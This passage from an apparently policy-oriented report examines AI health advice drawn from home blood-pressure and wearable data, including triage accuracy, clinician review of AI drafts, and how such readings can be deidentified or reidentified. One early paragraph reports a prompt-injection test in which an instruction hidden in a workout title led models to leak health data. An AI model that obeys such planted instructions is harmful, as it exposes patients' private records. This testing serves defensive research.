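If a broker like this handled the readings from Ruth's blood pressure cuff, an assistant planning her day might receive only the fact that her pressure was higher than usual. A health adviser with wider permission could receive the daily figures. The broker also records every release and refusal, which would help Ruth or a regulator find out later who had received which information.

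Kodathala and colleagues compared three ways of giving an AI system access to 45 days of records: putting them all in the prompt, providing unrestricted lookup tools, or using the broker. They asked nine models 100 questions about ten synthetic people. Accuracy was 83 per cent with the full records, 82 per cent with the unrestricted tools and 97 per cent with the broker. About half of the broker's 14-point gain over full records disappeared when they excluded runs that hit a length limit and a question whose correct answer matched the broker's own rule. Most of the gain came from weaker models, as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were already close to perfect without the broker.

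Providing the full records gave the model about 12.5 times as much health data as the broker did. Open tools gave it slightly less than the broker, but the model could still get any of the remaining data with one request.

The team also tried to make the models disclose too much, for example by hiding an instruction in the title of a workout. Models leaked information in 55 per cent of runs with full records, 24 per cent with open tools and 0.3 per cent with the broker. The broker's one failure in these tests was a number that a model had made up, because the broker had withheld every figure that counted as a leak. The three leading commercial models almost never leaked under any arrangement. For them, the broker's remaining privacy benefit is that the company running the model never receives the rest of the record.

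Withholding data also lowered accuracy on PHIA, a benchmark of factual questions about wearable data. Models answered 50 per cent of the answerable questions correctly with the broker, against 56 per cent with full records. GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 65 per cent to 45. With the broker, models declined more of the questions outside its scope, 84 per cent against 48, but they could have answered 26 of those 60 questions from the full records.

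Many of the errors came from the minimisation itself. When asked on how many days a value had crossed a threshold, the broker often released only a yes or no. If Ruth asked on how many mornings her blood pressure had exceeded 140, a "yes" would not give her the number. Kodathala and colleagues then changed the release rule and the planner's instructions. They tested six open-weight models on new answerable questions. When the team scored the questions as worded, the models scored 55 per cent with both the revised broker and full records. By the benchmark's own answer key, they still did worse with the broker, scoring 40 per cent compared with 47 per cent with full records.

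Neither test involved medical advice, where limiting the data could do more harm. An adviser that saw only Ruth's blood pressure would miss the short nights and restaurant meals that might explain the rise. Rules on minimisation would therefore have to define "necessary" broadly enough to allow safe advice, and companies would have an incentive to interpret it even more broadly.

Patients could also keep their data at home. In *HiMe*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a health agent that can run entirely on the user's own hardware. On questions about wearable data, the best local models scored 91 per cent, while three commercial models scored between 76 and 94 per cent. The smallest model failed every question and often invented numbers. The better local models need a powerful computer, so this option would suit Ruth only if she owned one or if the models became small enough to run on an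 ordinary one.

### Research

Strict rules could also make research harder and eventually lead to worse treatment for patients like Ruth. Researchers need data from many people, and some groups agree to share more readily than others. Evans warns that if older white men consent most often, an AI system trained on the resulting data may give less reliable advice to women and poorer patients.

Supporters can reply that privacy law need not require individual consent for every study. Cassidy's bill exempts research overseen by a review board from its limits on collection and retention, and the European Health Data Space relies on permits and an opt-out. An opt-out can still bias a dataset if some groups use it more than others, but probably less than an opt-in system would. But permits cause delays, and it is not yet clear how quickly the European system can issue them.

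Weak rules also do not guarantee that researchers can get the data. Duan and Morten cite a survey of 222 groups of apps linked to wellness devices, in which 64 per cent reported that they did not share data with other apps or services. Companies have commercial reasons to keep the data to themselves, since customers can switch to a competitor more easily if they can take their readings with them. A right to move data, like the one in the Data Act, would let Ruth give her readings to a blood pressure study even if the maker of her cuff preferred to keep them.

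## How often the advice is wrong and whether clinicians catch it

The wellness, device and clinician approaches all depend on how often the advice is seriously wrong and whether anyone catches it. Researchers have studied both questions, but mostly with invented patients and with models that have since been replaced.

### How clinicians rate the answers

*Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison of AI and human advice on self-monitored data. The researchers took 12 real glucose traces from public research datasets and invented a patient to fit each one. Six senior diabetes specialists from British hospitals took two cases each and answered 12 questions per case, as if writing to the patient. The questions ranged from the meaning of a glucose pattern to coping with frustration.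 A system built on GPT-5.1 answered the same 144 questions using graphs, the patient's story, glucose statistics calculated by ordinary code, and short extracts from guidelines and other reference material.

Three of the specialists then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being told who had written it. They never scored their own answers. The AI's answers averaged 4.37 and the clinicians' 3.58. The gap was about one point for empathy and for practical next steps, but only 0.56 for clinical accuracy. The AI also wrote nearly three times as much (211 words against 73), but length did not explain its higher scores.

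The AI's and clinicians' answers were rated about equally safe. Raters recorded a major concern in 3 of 432 ratings of AI answers and 3 of 432 ratings of clinicians' answers, and a minor concern in 40 and 42 respectively. Three specialists rated each answer, so the three major concerns about AI could all be about one answer or about as many as three. At least one specialist therefore had a major concern about between 0.7 and 2.1 per cent of the AI answers.

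Raters correctly guessed the source 81 per cent of the time, so the comparison was only partly blind. They disagreed most about clinical accuracy. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the reliability of a single rater's accuracy score was 0.09, so three other specialists might have scored the same answer differently. Of the 23 written comments on flagged answers, 15 concerned whether a patient qualified under National Health Service rules for a GLP-1 drug, a type used for diabetes and weight loss, and 13 of those 15 were about the AI. A patient who got such an answer would learn at her next appointment that she was ineligible, which is annoying but not dangerous.

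A larger gap is that Guo and colleagues had told the system not to recommend starting a medicine or changing a dose. Their result is encouraging for messages that explain Ruth's week to her, but it provides almost no evidence about messages that say her dose looks too low.

Ratings of food advice show a similar pattern. In *Using Large Language Models to Generate Dietary Feedback Similar to Human Experts*, Dai, Cui and colleagues (2026) chose 20 real meal records from a Chinese weight-management app and asked four dietitians to rate feedback on them without knowing its source. GPT-4 scored higher than the human experts for empathy. A small model the team trained for the task did not differ significantly from the experts in professionalism, which covered nutritional accuracy, but with only 20 meals the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. All the models date from the GPT-3.5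 and GPT-4 period, and a current model would probably do at least as well with Ruth's salty dinners.

Nobody in either study received the advice and decided whether to follow it. The same was true of Google's tests of its Personal Health Agent, in which a language model simulated the patient.

### Whether the software recognises an emergency

An average score is a poor measure of how well the advice handles an emergency, because most of Ruth's mornings are not emergencies. Researchers who study urgent cases count under-triage, which is advice to seek less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage, which is advice to seek more urgent care than the patient needs.

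*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's product within days of its January launch, when it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. Doctors wrote 60 case descriptions, and three of the doctors set the correct urgency for each on a four-step scale from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department". The team ran every case in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race and sex, which produced 960 answers.

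In the result that drew attention, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (52 per cent), advising them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Those 64 answers came from only four case descriptions, which covered a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a shortage of insulin that lets acids build up in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a separate set of 128 answers about textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, the product missed none. The 52 per cent figure therefore does not describe emergencies in general. The failures occurred in conditions where the patient could still speak in full sentences but was in danger from what would happen over the next few hours.

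The product also erred towards caution. It advised 65 per cent of patients with harmless complaints to see a doctor, but none to go to an emergency department.

In the experiment, more data made the software much better at reassuring people who were well, but there was no sign that it got better at identifying people who were unwell. Half of the case descriptions included measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. For harmless complaints, the measurements raised accuracy from 34 to 95 per cent. For emergencies, under-triage was 56 per cent with measurements and 47 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. In another case, a patient described suicidal thoughts. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 versions without test results and in none of the 16 that included normal blood tests, although the tests had no bearing on the danger.

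Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) that the 52 per cent depends heavily on how the test was set up. The original prompt made the chatbot choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions, which is not how patients use chatbots. The team gave one version of each of the 60 cases to six newer models (GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, two Claude 4.6 models and two Gemini 3 models) and varied the format. The table shows the results for the four emergency cases.

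| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free prose | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free prose | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |

Every prose answer that counted as a miss was placed in the "within 24 to 48 hours" category. Typically, the model told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a glucose or ketone test was high. Two AI judges had to reduce this plan to a single letter, and often chose the less urgent one. A clinician who checked two of these answers considered both safe. In an asthma case the team wrote itself, the format had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it answered in its own words.

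The objection to the number holds, but it is weaker as a defence of ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test because it was unavailable in Australia. In every format, the models they did test also under-triaged the asthma case without measurements, although their clinician doubted that it required an emergency visit. About 60 per cent of all the prose answers made the next step depend on something the patient still had to check or report. If Ruth's cuff showed 190 over 115, a model would probably ask her to measure again and report any chest pain. The safety of that answer depends on whether she replies, which the test could not show because it ended after one message.

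Newer models still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* is a blinded comparison of three models on questions about breathing problems, and it includes 50 answers from each model to high-risk cases. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. Patients who pick a chatbot for its price or personality may therefore face very different risks. In July OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant had made "meaningful gains" in recognising when someone may need urgent care, but the model's launch announcement did not include a miss rate.

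Studies of older triage software in ordinary primary care are somewhat reassuring. According to *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, under-triage ranged from 2 to 17 per cent, and no study attributed a serious adverse event to the software. In one study, however, 53 per cent of the patients whom the software classed as emergencies had not visited an emergency department within 48 hours. Some of those warnings may have been false alarms, and others may have been correct but ignored by patients. The study's figure doesn't separate the two problems, which need opposite remedies.

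### One person's decade of watch data

Almost all of these tests began with tidy case descriptions. *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) describes a test closer to Ruth's situation. In January, a newspaper columnist connected ten years of his Apple Watch data to ChatGPT Health and asked it to grade his heart health. It gave him an F. His doctor said his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for a further fitness test.

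The grade rose to a D after he added his medical records. When he repeated the question, the grade varied between F and B. Anthropic's Claude, given the same kind of data, gave grades between C and B minus. OpenAI said that it could not reproduce the variation, but that ChatGPT might weigh data sources slightly differently between conversations. It also said that it was working on stability before the wider release.

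One user's experience can't establish an error rate, and the product has since changed models. The mistakes are still informative, because a test using written cases would have missed them. ChatGPT relied heavily on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise. Independent researchers have found that this estimate runs low by an average of 13 per cent. ChatGPT also treated jumps in the user's resting heart rate as a health signal, although they coincided with his buying a new watch. If Ruth replaced her cuff with one that read six points higher, her app could make the same mistake and tell her that her blood pressure was rising.

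### Trials that measured health

Few studies have tested whether good answers make patients healthier. *Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers 38 studies, published up to November 2025, of patient-facing chatbots for diabetes, high blood pressure, obesity and heart disease. Half were technical evaluations of the software rather than studies of the people using or assessing it. Four were randomised trials, each with 43 to 214 participants, and none was about high blood pressure.

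Only three of the 38 studies reported an objective measure of health. One was a randomised trial of 160 adults in Malaysia managing their weight. The second followed 50 people with high blood pressure in Nigeria without a comparison group, and the third had a single participant. Most of the models came from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families. These studies can't show whether a current system would lower Ruth's blood pressure, and they give no good reason to think it wouldn't.

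There are larger trials of automated programmes built for one purpose. In 2025 Mathioudakis and colleagues published a trial of 368 overweight adults with prediabetes, meaning blood glucose that is raised but below the level for diabetes. Their median age was 58, the same as Ruth's. Under the trial's protocol, *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention*, half were to receive a fully automated app and a connected scale, and half a referral to a standard year-long programme with a human coach.

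*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, describes a trial in which 31.7 per cent of the AI group and 31.9 per cent of the coached group had met a combined target for weight, activity and glucose after 12 months. The trial was designed to show that the app was not much worse than coaching, and its confidence limit ruled out a shortfall of more than 8.2 percentage points. Another review, *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, points out that more people started and completed the AI programme, but this did not lead to better clinical results. Because everyone was offered a programme, the trial could not show how either compared with doing nothing.

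An earlier trial did make that kind of comparison for Alive-PD, a fully automated programme that set weekly diet and exercise goals based on people's own reports of their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* reports that HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over several months, fell by 0.26 percentage points in six months with the programme and by 0.18 with usual care. The difference was statistically significant but small.

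The trial closest to testing dose advice is also the smallest. In 2023 Nayak and colleagues compared a conversational AI system with standard care for 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who were starting or adjusting insulin. The AI group reached the best dose in 15 days, while the comparison group took more than 56. Glucose was under control in 81 per cent of the AI group and 25 per cent of the comparison group. If a bigger trial found similar results, it would be hard to justify keeping such systems away from patients' doses, at least where a protocol and a care team set the limits.

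These results do not show whether the advice is safe. A system could persuade 99 people to walk more and tell the hundredth to ignore a stroke, and the group's average would still improve. Trials of this size also cannot rule out rare harms. Even if advice from the diabetes prevention app had seriously injured none of the roughly 184 people who received it, a standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of people) puts the true rate of serious injury at anything up to 1.6 per cent. That would be about 16,000 people in every million users.

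### What happens when doctors check AI drafts

Clinical oversight is meant to stop those rare bad messages. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does by planting errors in AI-written draft replies to patients. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area received 18 patient messages with draft replies, and that four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers then checked whether each doctor's edits removed the errors before the reply was "sent".

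Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors (65 to 75 per cent) failed to deal adequately with the errors, according to Epocrates' summary.

This is not a reliable estimate of the miss rate for doctors in general. The experiment covered one hospital system and four errors, and harder or easier errors would have produced a different figure. The doctors knew that no real patient was waiting, which may have made them less careful. But nearly a quarter of the drafts were wrong, and a doctor who sees one wrong draft in 30 has more reason to trust the next one and may read it faster.

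*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, clinicians used the drafts sparingly and almost always had to edit them before sending. The pilots recorded how much the text changed, but that doesn't show how many errors remained, because a doctor can shorten a draft and soften its tone and still leave in a wrong dose.

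Careful checking also takes time that the software was supposed to save. In the same review, time savings were inconsistent, even though many clinicians felt less burdened. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 patient conversations found that the drafts could add editing work, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one," said Sarah Preum, one of the researchers. This makes drafts harder to review, because fluent writing doesn't alert the clinician to poor reasoning.

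Ruth's messages might be harder to check than these drafts, because to check "your average is steady", a nurse has to open the readings and see which days the software counted.

### When the doctor and the software disagree

Unlike planted errors, real dosing decisions often have no known right answer, so it can be hard to tell whether a doctor who overrules software has caught a mistake. One example is CURATE.AI, a dosing system tested at a Singapore hospital between 2022 and 2023. It fits a curve to one patient's responses to different doses, rather than using a language model, and recommends the dose at the lowest point of the curve that meets the target.

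In *Preliminary insights into artificial intelligence guided dosing in hypertension and diabetes*, Sumner, Motani and colleagues (2026) hoped to recruit 40 patients but recruited 18. The system needed data on each patient's response to at least three doses, but most patients had stable conditions and their doctors seldom changed their treatment. Only three patients reached the stage where the system could advise on doses, and it never produced a usable recommendation for one of them.

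For a 30-year-old man with high blood pressure, the system recommended 7.5 milligrams of amlodipine, a common blood pressure drug, at all four visits. His doctor prescribed that dose each time, but had received the recommendation before deciding, so the agreement may partly reflect its influence. The recommendation also depended on which readings were used. Calculations that included home readings gave 7.5 milligrams at every visit, while one based on single clinic readings gave 10 milligrams at three of them, and the researchers used the majority result.

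The other patient was a 62-year-old woman with diabetes. The system recommended 36 to 38 units of insulin at every visit, and her doctor prescribed 34 at the first three and 38 at the fourth. The doctor may have protected her from too much insulin for three months, or the software may have been right all along and the doctor slow to act. The researchers measured nothing that could show which explanation is right. A clinic that counted overrides as caught errors would credit this doctor with catching three, when the software may have made none.

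Clinicians also disagree with each other. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a doctor re-examine 15 contested triage answers, and the doctor's own judgement of urgency fell within the benchmark's accepted range for only six. Any figure for "seriously wrong" advice therefore depends partly on who judged it.

### How many errors get through

A rough calculation can combine the two questions of how often the advice is wrong and how often reviewers notice. Suppose Ruth's clinic grows until its system sends 1,000 messages a day, and that:

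- 3 per cent of the messages, or 30 a day, are seriously wrong;
- a reviewer misses 40 per cent of the errors in the messages she reads;
- software can flag a tenth of the messages, and that tenth contains 80 per cent of the errors.

All of these inputs are assumptions. The first is slightly above the range in the glucose study, and the second is more favorable to doctors than the results of the planted-error experiment. No study described here measured anything like the third.

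If clinicians read everything, they miss 40 per cent of 30 errors, so 12 reach patients. If they read only the flagged 100 messages, they see 24 of the errors and miss 9.6. The six errors in the unflagged messages go straight out, which makes 15.6 in all. As a formula, the number that gets through is

errors sent = N × p × [1 − f × (1 − m)]

where N is the number of messages, p the share that are wrong, f the share of errors that reviewers get to see, and m the share of those that they miss.

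| What the clinic does | Messages read | Serious errors that reach patients each day |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 30 |
| Reads everything, misses 40% | 1,000 | 12 |
| Reads the flagged tenth, misses 40% | 100 | 15.6 |
| Reads the flagged tenth, misses 20% | 100 | 10.8 |
| Reads a flagged tenth that holds only half the errors, misses 40% | 100 | 21 |
| Reads everything, misses 70% | 1,000 | 21 |
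| Reads the flagged tenth, misses 70% | 100 | 22.8 |

Under the original assumptions, reading all 1,000 messages instead of only the flagged 100 prevents just 3.6 more errors a day. At 30 seconds each, reading them all would take more than eight hours, while reading the flagged ones would take 50 minutes. In the same eight hours, the clinic could spend five minutes on each flagged message. If the extra time brought the miss rate below 25 per cent, selective review would let fewer errors through than reading every message for 30 seconds.

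The last two rows use the middle of the range of miss rates that Biro and colleagues found. That rate may fit the flagged messages best, because 24 of those 100 messages are wrong, close to the 4 in 18 that doctors in the study faced. At that rate, review of either kind stops less than a third of the errors. Review still helps, but a regulator who waived device testing because clinicians check the messages would be relying on a weak safeguard.

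The assumption about flagging is the most doubtful. If the model that wrote the message also decides what to flag, it will tend to miss its own errors. For example, a model that wrongly classifies Ruth's dizziness as harmless is unlikely to send the conversation to a nurse. Separate flagging rules would probably work better, but someone would have to measure how many errors they caught.

An error that gets through review may not injure Ruth, because she may ignore the message or ring her doctor anyway. The calculation also leaves out the harm that review can do, for example by delaying a correct warning.

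### Which results are out of date, and what would settle the matter

None of the chatbot tests above used ChatGPT's current GPT-6 models. How much that matters varies from one finding to the next.

| Finding | System tested | Would a newer model change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists preferred AI answers on glucose | GPT-5.1 | Probably not, or it would widen the gap |
| Half of emergency answers under-triaged | ChatGPT Health on GPT-5 mini | Quite possibly, and it partly reflected the test's format |
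| High-risk breathing cases under-triaged | ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 | The rate may fall; nobody should assume it is zero |
| Heart grade swung from F to B | ChatGPT Health in January | Possibly, but someone needs to repeat the test |
| Few trials with health outcomes | Mostly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | No, only new trials can fill the gap |
| Doctors missed most planted errors | Errors inserted by researchers | Not directly, since the doctors are the ones being tested |
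| Doctor and software disagreed on insulin | A fitted curve | No |

Better models could make review less effective. If the error rate fell from 3 per cent to 0.3, a clinician would read more than 300 good messages for each bad one, and few people stay alert through that. But even if reviewers missed every error, three a day would reach patients, compared with 12 under the original assumptions. If models keep improving, accuracy may therefore protect patients more than review does, which would weaken the case for making a clinician's approval the main safeguard.

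Two studies would help most. The cheaper one would give the actual product months of realistic cuff readings and test it in conversation. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for a version of this test in which researchers script the patient's replies, so the software can ask its questions before anyone scores its advice. The cases should include some that could lead to false reassurance, such as a normal-looking average that hides several dangerous readings, because the wellness approach depends on false reassurance being rare.

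The other is a large randomised trial in people like Ruth, who already have a diagnosis and a prescription. One group would measure their blood pressure at home as usual. A second would also get AI messages directly, and a third would get the same messages, but with a clinician reviewing those that were flagged. After a year, the investigators would compare blood pressure and, separately, serious harms such as fainting, unadvised dose changes and late arrival at hospital. They could also plant errors among the messages awaiting review, as long as they removed any that the clinicians missed before patients saw them.

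Such a trial would have to be far bigger than any described here. If 1 per cent of patients suffered a serious harm in a year without the AI, and investigators wanted an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 1.5 per cent, they would need about 7,700 people in each group, or about 23,000 in all. That is more than 60 times the size of the diabetes prevention trial. A university would struggle to recruit that many, but a company with hundreds of millions of users asking it health questions every week would not. The company would need an ethics committee's approval and would have to keep the model fixed or record every change, since no recent version of ChatGPT has lasted a year.

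## Whether self-monitored data can be deidentified

A trial with 23,000 participants would produce a year of readings from each, and other researchers would want to use them. The investigators would normally deidentify the readings before sharing them, by removing or altering details so that the data no longer readily point to a person. Whether this works matters because HIPAA stops restricting what a clinic does with Ruth's readings once the clinic has deidentified them, and the GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data.

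Self-monitored data are harder to deidentify than a single laboratory result because the readings form a pattern. A step count for one day reveals very little about a patient's identity. But a watch's motion sensor records wrist movement many times a second, and that raw signal can be distinctive enough for software to pick the patient out among a few hundred people.

### The legal tests

HIPAA gives clinics two ways to deidentify data, and Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI*, describe both. Under the Safe Harbor method, a clinic removes 18 kinds of identifier:

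- names, and full-face photographs or comparable images;
- places smaller than a state, although the first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover;
- dates related to the person, apart from the year, and exact ages over 89;
- telephone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and internet protocol (IP) addresses;
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers;
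- vehicle and device identifiers, including serial numbers;
- biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voiceprints;
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

It is unclear how the items on biometric identifiers and unique characteristics apply to self-monitored data. If software can recognise Ruth from the way her wrist moves, the raw signal looks like a biometric identifier, and the clinic would have to delete it. But researchers have not traditionally treated motion data, heart traces or glucose readings as biometric identifiers, and Hallaj and colleagues note that institutions differ over what counts as identifying.

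The other method is expert determination, in which an expert certifies that the risk of reidentification (linking deidentified data back to a known person) is minimal. The expert can use any suitable technique, and could let a clinic keep exact dates or require it to reduce the detail in a signal that Safe Harbor would allow unchanged. The result depends heavily on what the expert thinks an attacker already knows.

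App companies that HIPAA does not cover need not use either of its deidentification methods. According to Hallaj and colleagues, makers of glucose monitors claim to deidentify users' data but usually do not explain how.

European law distinguishes pseudonymised data from anonymous data. If a hospital replaces a patient's name with a code that someone can still reverse, the data are pseudonymised, and the GDPR still protects them as personal data. They become anonymous only if nobody can reasonably trace them back to the patient. This leaves open whose ability to trace them matters.

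The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 4 September 2025 that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them (Court of Justice of the EU, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept*, 2025). The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failed banks, had collected comments from one bank's former shareholders and creditors and passed some of them in pseudonymised form to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the board had not told them about the transfer. The court found that if pseudonymisation effectively prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal data for that recipient. But the board's duty to inform people depended on whether the board itself could identify them when it collected the comments, so the duty applied even if Deloitte could not identify anyone.

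The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions. The law firm Baker Botts' commentary *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation in the same words as that regulation, so the ruling also guides private companies.

If Ruth lived in France, her hospital could send her readings, in coded form, to a university laboratory that had no means of identifying her. The readings might then be personal data for the hospital but not for the laboratory, and the hospital would still have to tell her about the laboratory. If the hospital sent the same file to the maker of her cuff, the file would probably be personal data for the company too, because the company could compare it with its customers' readings.

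The EU may soon amend these rules. On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed their position on a package of changes (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

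### What remains of Ruth's data

Suppose Ruth's clinic ran the trial and applied Safe Harbor to three days of her data, including the Saturday night when her cuff showed 190 over 115.

| | What the clinic holds | What it releases |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Ruth, record number 48213 | Patient 7 |
| Age | Born 14 March 1968 | 58 |
| Home | ZIP code 95616 | ZIP area 956 |
| Cuff | Serial number C-20771 | Nothing |
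| First reading | Thursday 8 October 2026: 144 over 88 | Day 1, 2026: 144 over 88 |
| Second reading | Friday 9 October 2026: 147 over 90 | Day 2, 2026: 147 over 90 |
| Third reading | Saturday 10 October 2026, 10 pm: 190 over 115 | Day 3, 2026: 190 over 115 |
| Steps on those days | 6,214; 4,870; 7,932 | 6,214; 4,870; 7,932 |

The medical content remains intact, as researchers would want. A stranger who downloaded the file could not easily work out that Patient 7 is Ruth. The company that made her cuff could, if it keeps readings in its own cloud service, because it would have the same three readings next to her name. An employee there could search for 144 over 88, then 147 over 90, then 190 over 115, and would probably find one customer without using any machine learning.

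*Aim High, Stay Private* (Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar search of data from a study of about 600 students at the University of Vermont. The students wore Oura rings, which measure sleep and heart rate, and answered weekly surveys. The team compared a file of ring data with a file of survey answers, looking for rows with the same week, the same stress score and nearly the same hours of sleep. Four rows matched. Both files came from the same study, and the matches linked records without revealing names, but an attacker who already held an identified copy of the survey could have used the same method to identify students.

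### k-anonymity, and why a long series defeats it

Age and ZIP code are quasi-identifiers, details that identify nobody on their own but may do so in combination. *Does de-identification of data from wearable Biometric Monitoring Technologies* (Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known case from the 1990s in which a researcher identified the governor of Massachusetts in seemingly deidentified insurance data on state employees.

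One standard defence is k-anonymity, which requires every record to share its combination of quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others. The clinic can achieve this by replacing exact details with broader ones, as in this invented example with six patients.

| Patient | Exact details | Released details | Average blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Woman, 58, 95616 | Woman, 55–59, 956 | 146 over 89 |
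| B | Woman, 56, 95618 | Woman, 55–59, 956 | 128 over 79 |
| C | Woman, 59, 95695 | Woman, 55–59, 956 | 151 over 92 |
| D | Man, 61, 95616 | Man, 60–64, 956 | 134 over 82 |
| E | Man, 64, 95691 | Man, 60–64, 956 | 139 over 85 |
| F | Man, 62, 95608 | Man, 60–64, 956 | 122 over 76 |

Anyone who knows Ruth's age, sex and ZIP code can find her row from the exact details, but the released details match three rows, so k is 3. This protection is incomplete. If all three women had high blood pressure, an attacker would learn that Ruth has it without knowing which row is hers. Stricter versions of the method address this. The l-diversity version requires the sensitive values in each group to vary, and t-closeness requires their distribution in each group to resemble that in the whole dataset.

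None of this works well for a series of readings. If the clinic releases Ruth's blood pressure for every morning instead of one average, an attacker who has some of those readings from elsewhere can use them as quasi-identifiers too. Even if the upper figure could take only ten values each morning, a week would have 10 million possible sequences. Many of these are unlikely because real readings cluster around a person's usual level, but the number of plausible sequences still grows quickly with each extra day. Almost every patient's series soon becomes unique, so k falls to 1.

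To restore a k of 3, the clinic would have to simplify Ruth's series until it matched those of two other women. Suppose it recorded only whether each morning's reading was above 140. There would still be 128 possible patterns in a week and more than a billion in 30 days, so a month of even this crude record could be unique.

### Daily totals and raw motion

Ruth's readings next month will differ from this month's, so even if this month's are unique to her, an attacker can recognise her in new data only by finding something in the pattern that stays the same. Several research teams have tested whether machine learning can do this.

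Na, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, used data from two rounds of a US national health survey in which 14,451 people wore a motion sensor on the hip for a week. They totaled each person's activity in 20-minute blocks and trained a model on the data from Monday to Wednesday. They then tested whether the model could match each person's Thursday and Friday data to the right record. The model could also use six personal details that Safe Harbor allows: age, sex, education, household income, ethnicity and country of birth.

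The best model matched about 95 per cent of adults and 87 per cent of children in the first round, and slightly fewer in the second. The results for the 4,720 adults in the first round show how much the sensor data contributed to the matching.

| What the model could use | Adults it matched |
|---|---|
| Six personal details, no activity data | 81% |
| Six details and activity in 20-minute blocks | 95% |
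| Six details and daily activity totals | 87% |
| Age, sex and activity in 20-minute blocks | 32% |
| Activity in 20-minute blocks alone | 6% |
| Daily activity totals alone | 0.2% |

The personal details accounted for most of the matches. Activity in 20-minute blocks alone matched about 280 of the 4,720 adults, far more than the one that guessing would be expected to match, but it left most of them unidentified. Daily totals alone matched about 11. A clinic that released Ruth's daily steps would therefore reduce her risk of being reidentified more by withholding her income and country of birth than by making the step counts less precise.

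Even the 81 per cent is specific to a survey of this size. Hallaj and colleagues distinguish between being unique in a sample and being unique in the population. Ruth might be the only woman of her age, income, education and background among 4,720 adults, while thousands of women across the country share those details. An attacker who knew she had taken part would find her row, but one who only suspected it might identify the wrong woman.

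Raw motion data is much more revealing. *WristPrint* (Saleheen, Ullah and colleagues, 2021) used data from 353 employees who wore a wrist sensor for ten weeks. The sensors recorded movement 25 times a second and produced more than 190,000 hours of usable data. The researchers trained a neural network on data from 226 of these people, then tested it on new data from both those people and others. The network split the signal into 20-second pieces, estimated the probability that each piece came from each of the 226 people, and averaged each person's probabilities across the pieces. If no one's average exceeded a threshold, the result was "not present".

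The paper's best-known figure is an average reidentification risk of 96 per cent from one day of data. Later papers often give it as the accuracy of identification, but it combines two kinds of success:

risk = s × (share of known people matched correctly) + (1 − s) × (share of outsiders rejected correctly)

where s is the proportion of people whose data are in the database, here 226 out of 353, or 64 per cent. With an hour of walking, the network correctly matched 94 per cent of known people and wrongly accepted 1.75 per cent of outsiders, which gives a risk of about 95.5 per cent. For a full day, Saleheen and colleagues converted about ten hours of wear into the equivalent of 150 minutes of walking. Most of that day was spent sitting or standing, which reveals little per minute. Six minutes of exercise carried about the same risk as 40 minutes of walking.

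Each person also wore the same device throughout. Small manufacturing flaws make every motion sensor slightly different, and an earlier experiment that Saleheen and colleagues cite used such flaws to recognise 53 per cent of devices. Some of WristPrint's success may therefore come from recognising the device, which would not help an attacker whose data came from Ruth's previous watch. The network kept working across ten weeks, but nobody tested it after a year or after an injury that changed how someone moved.

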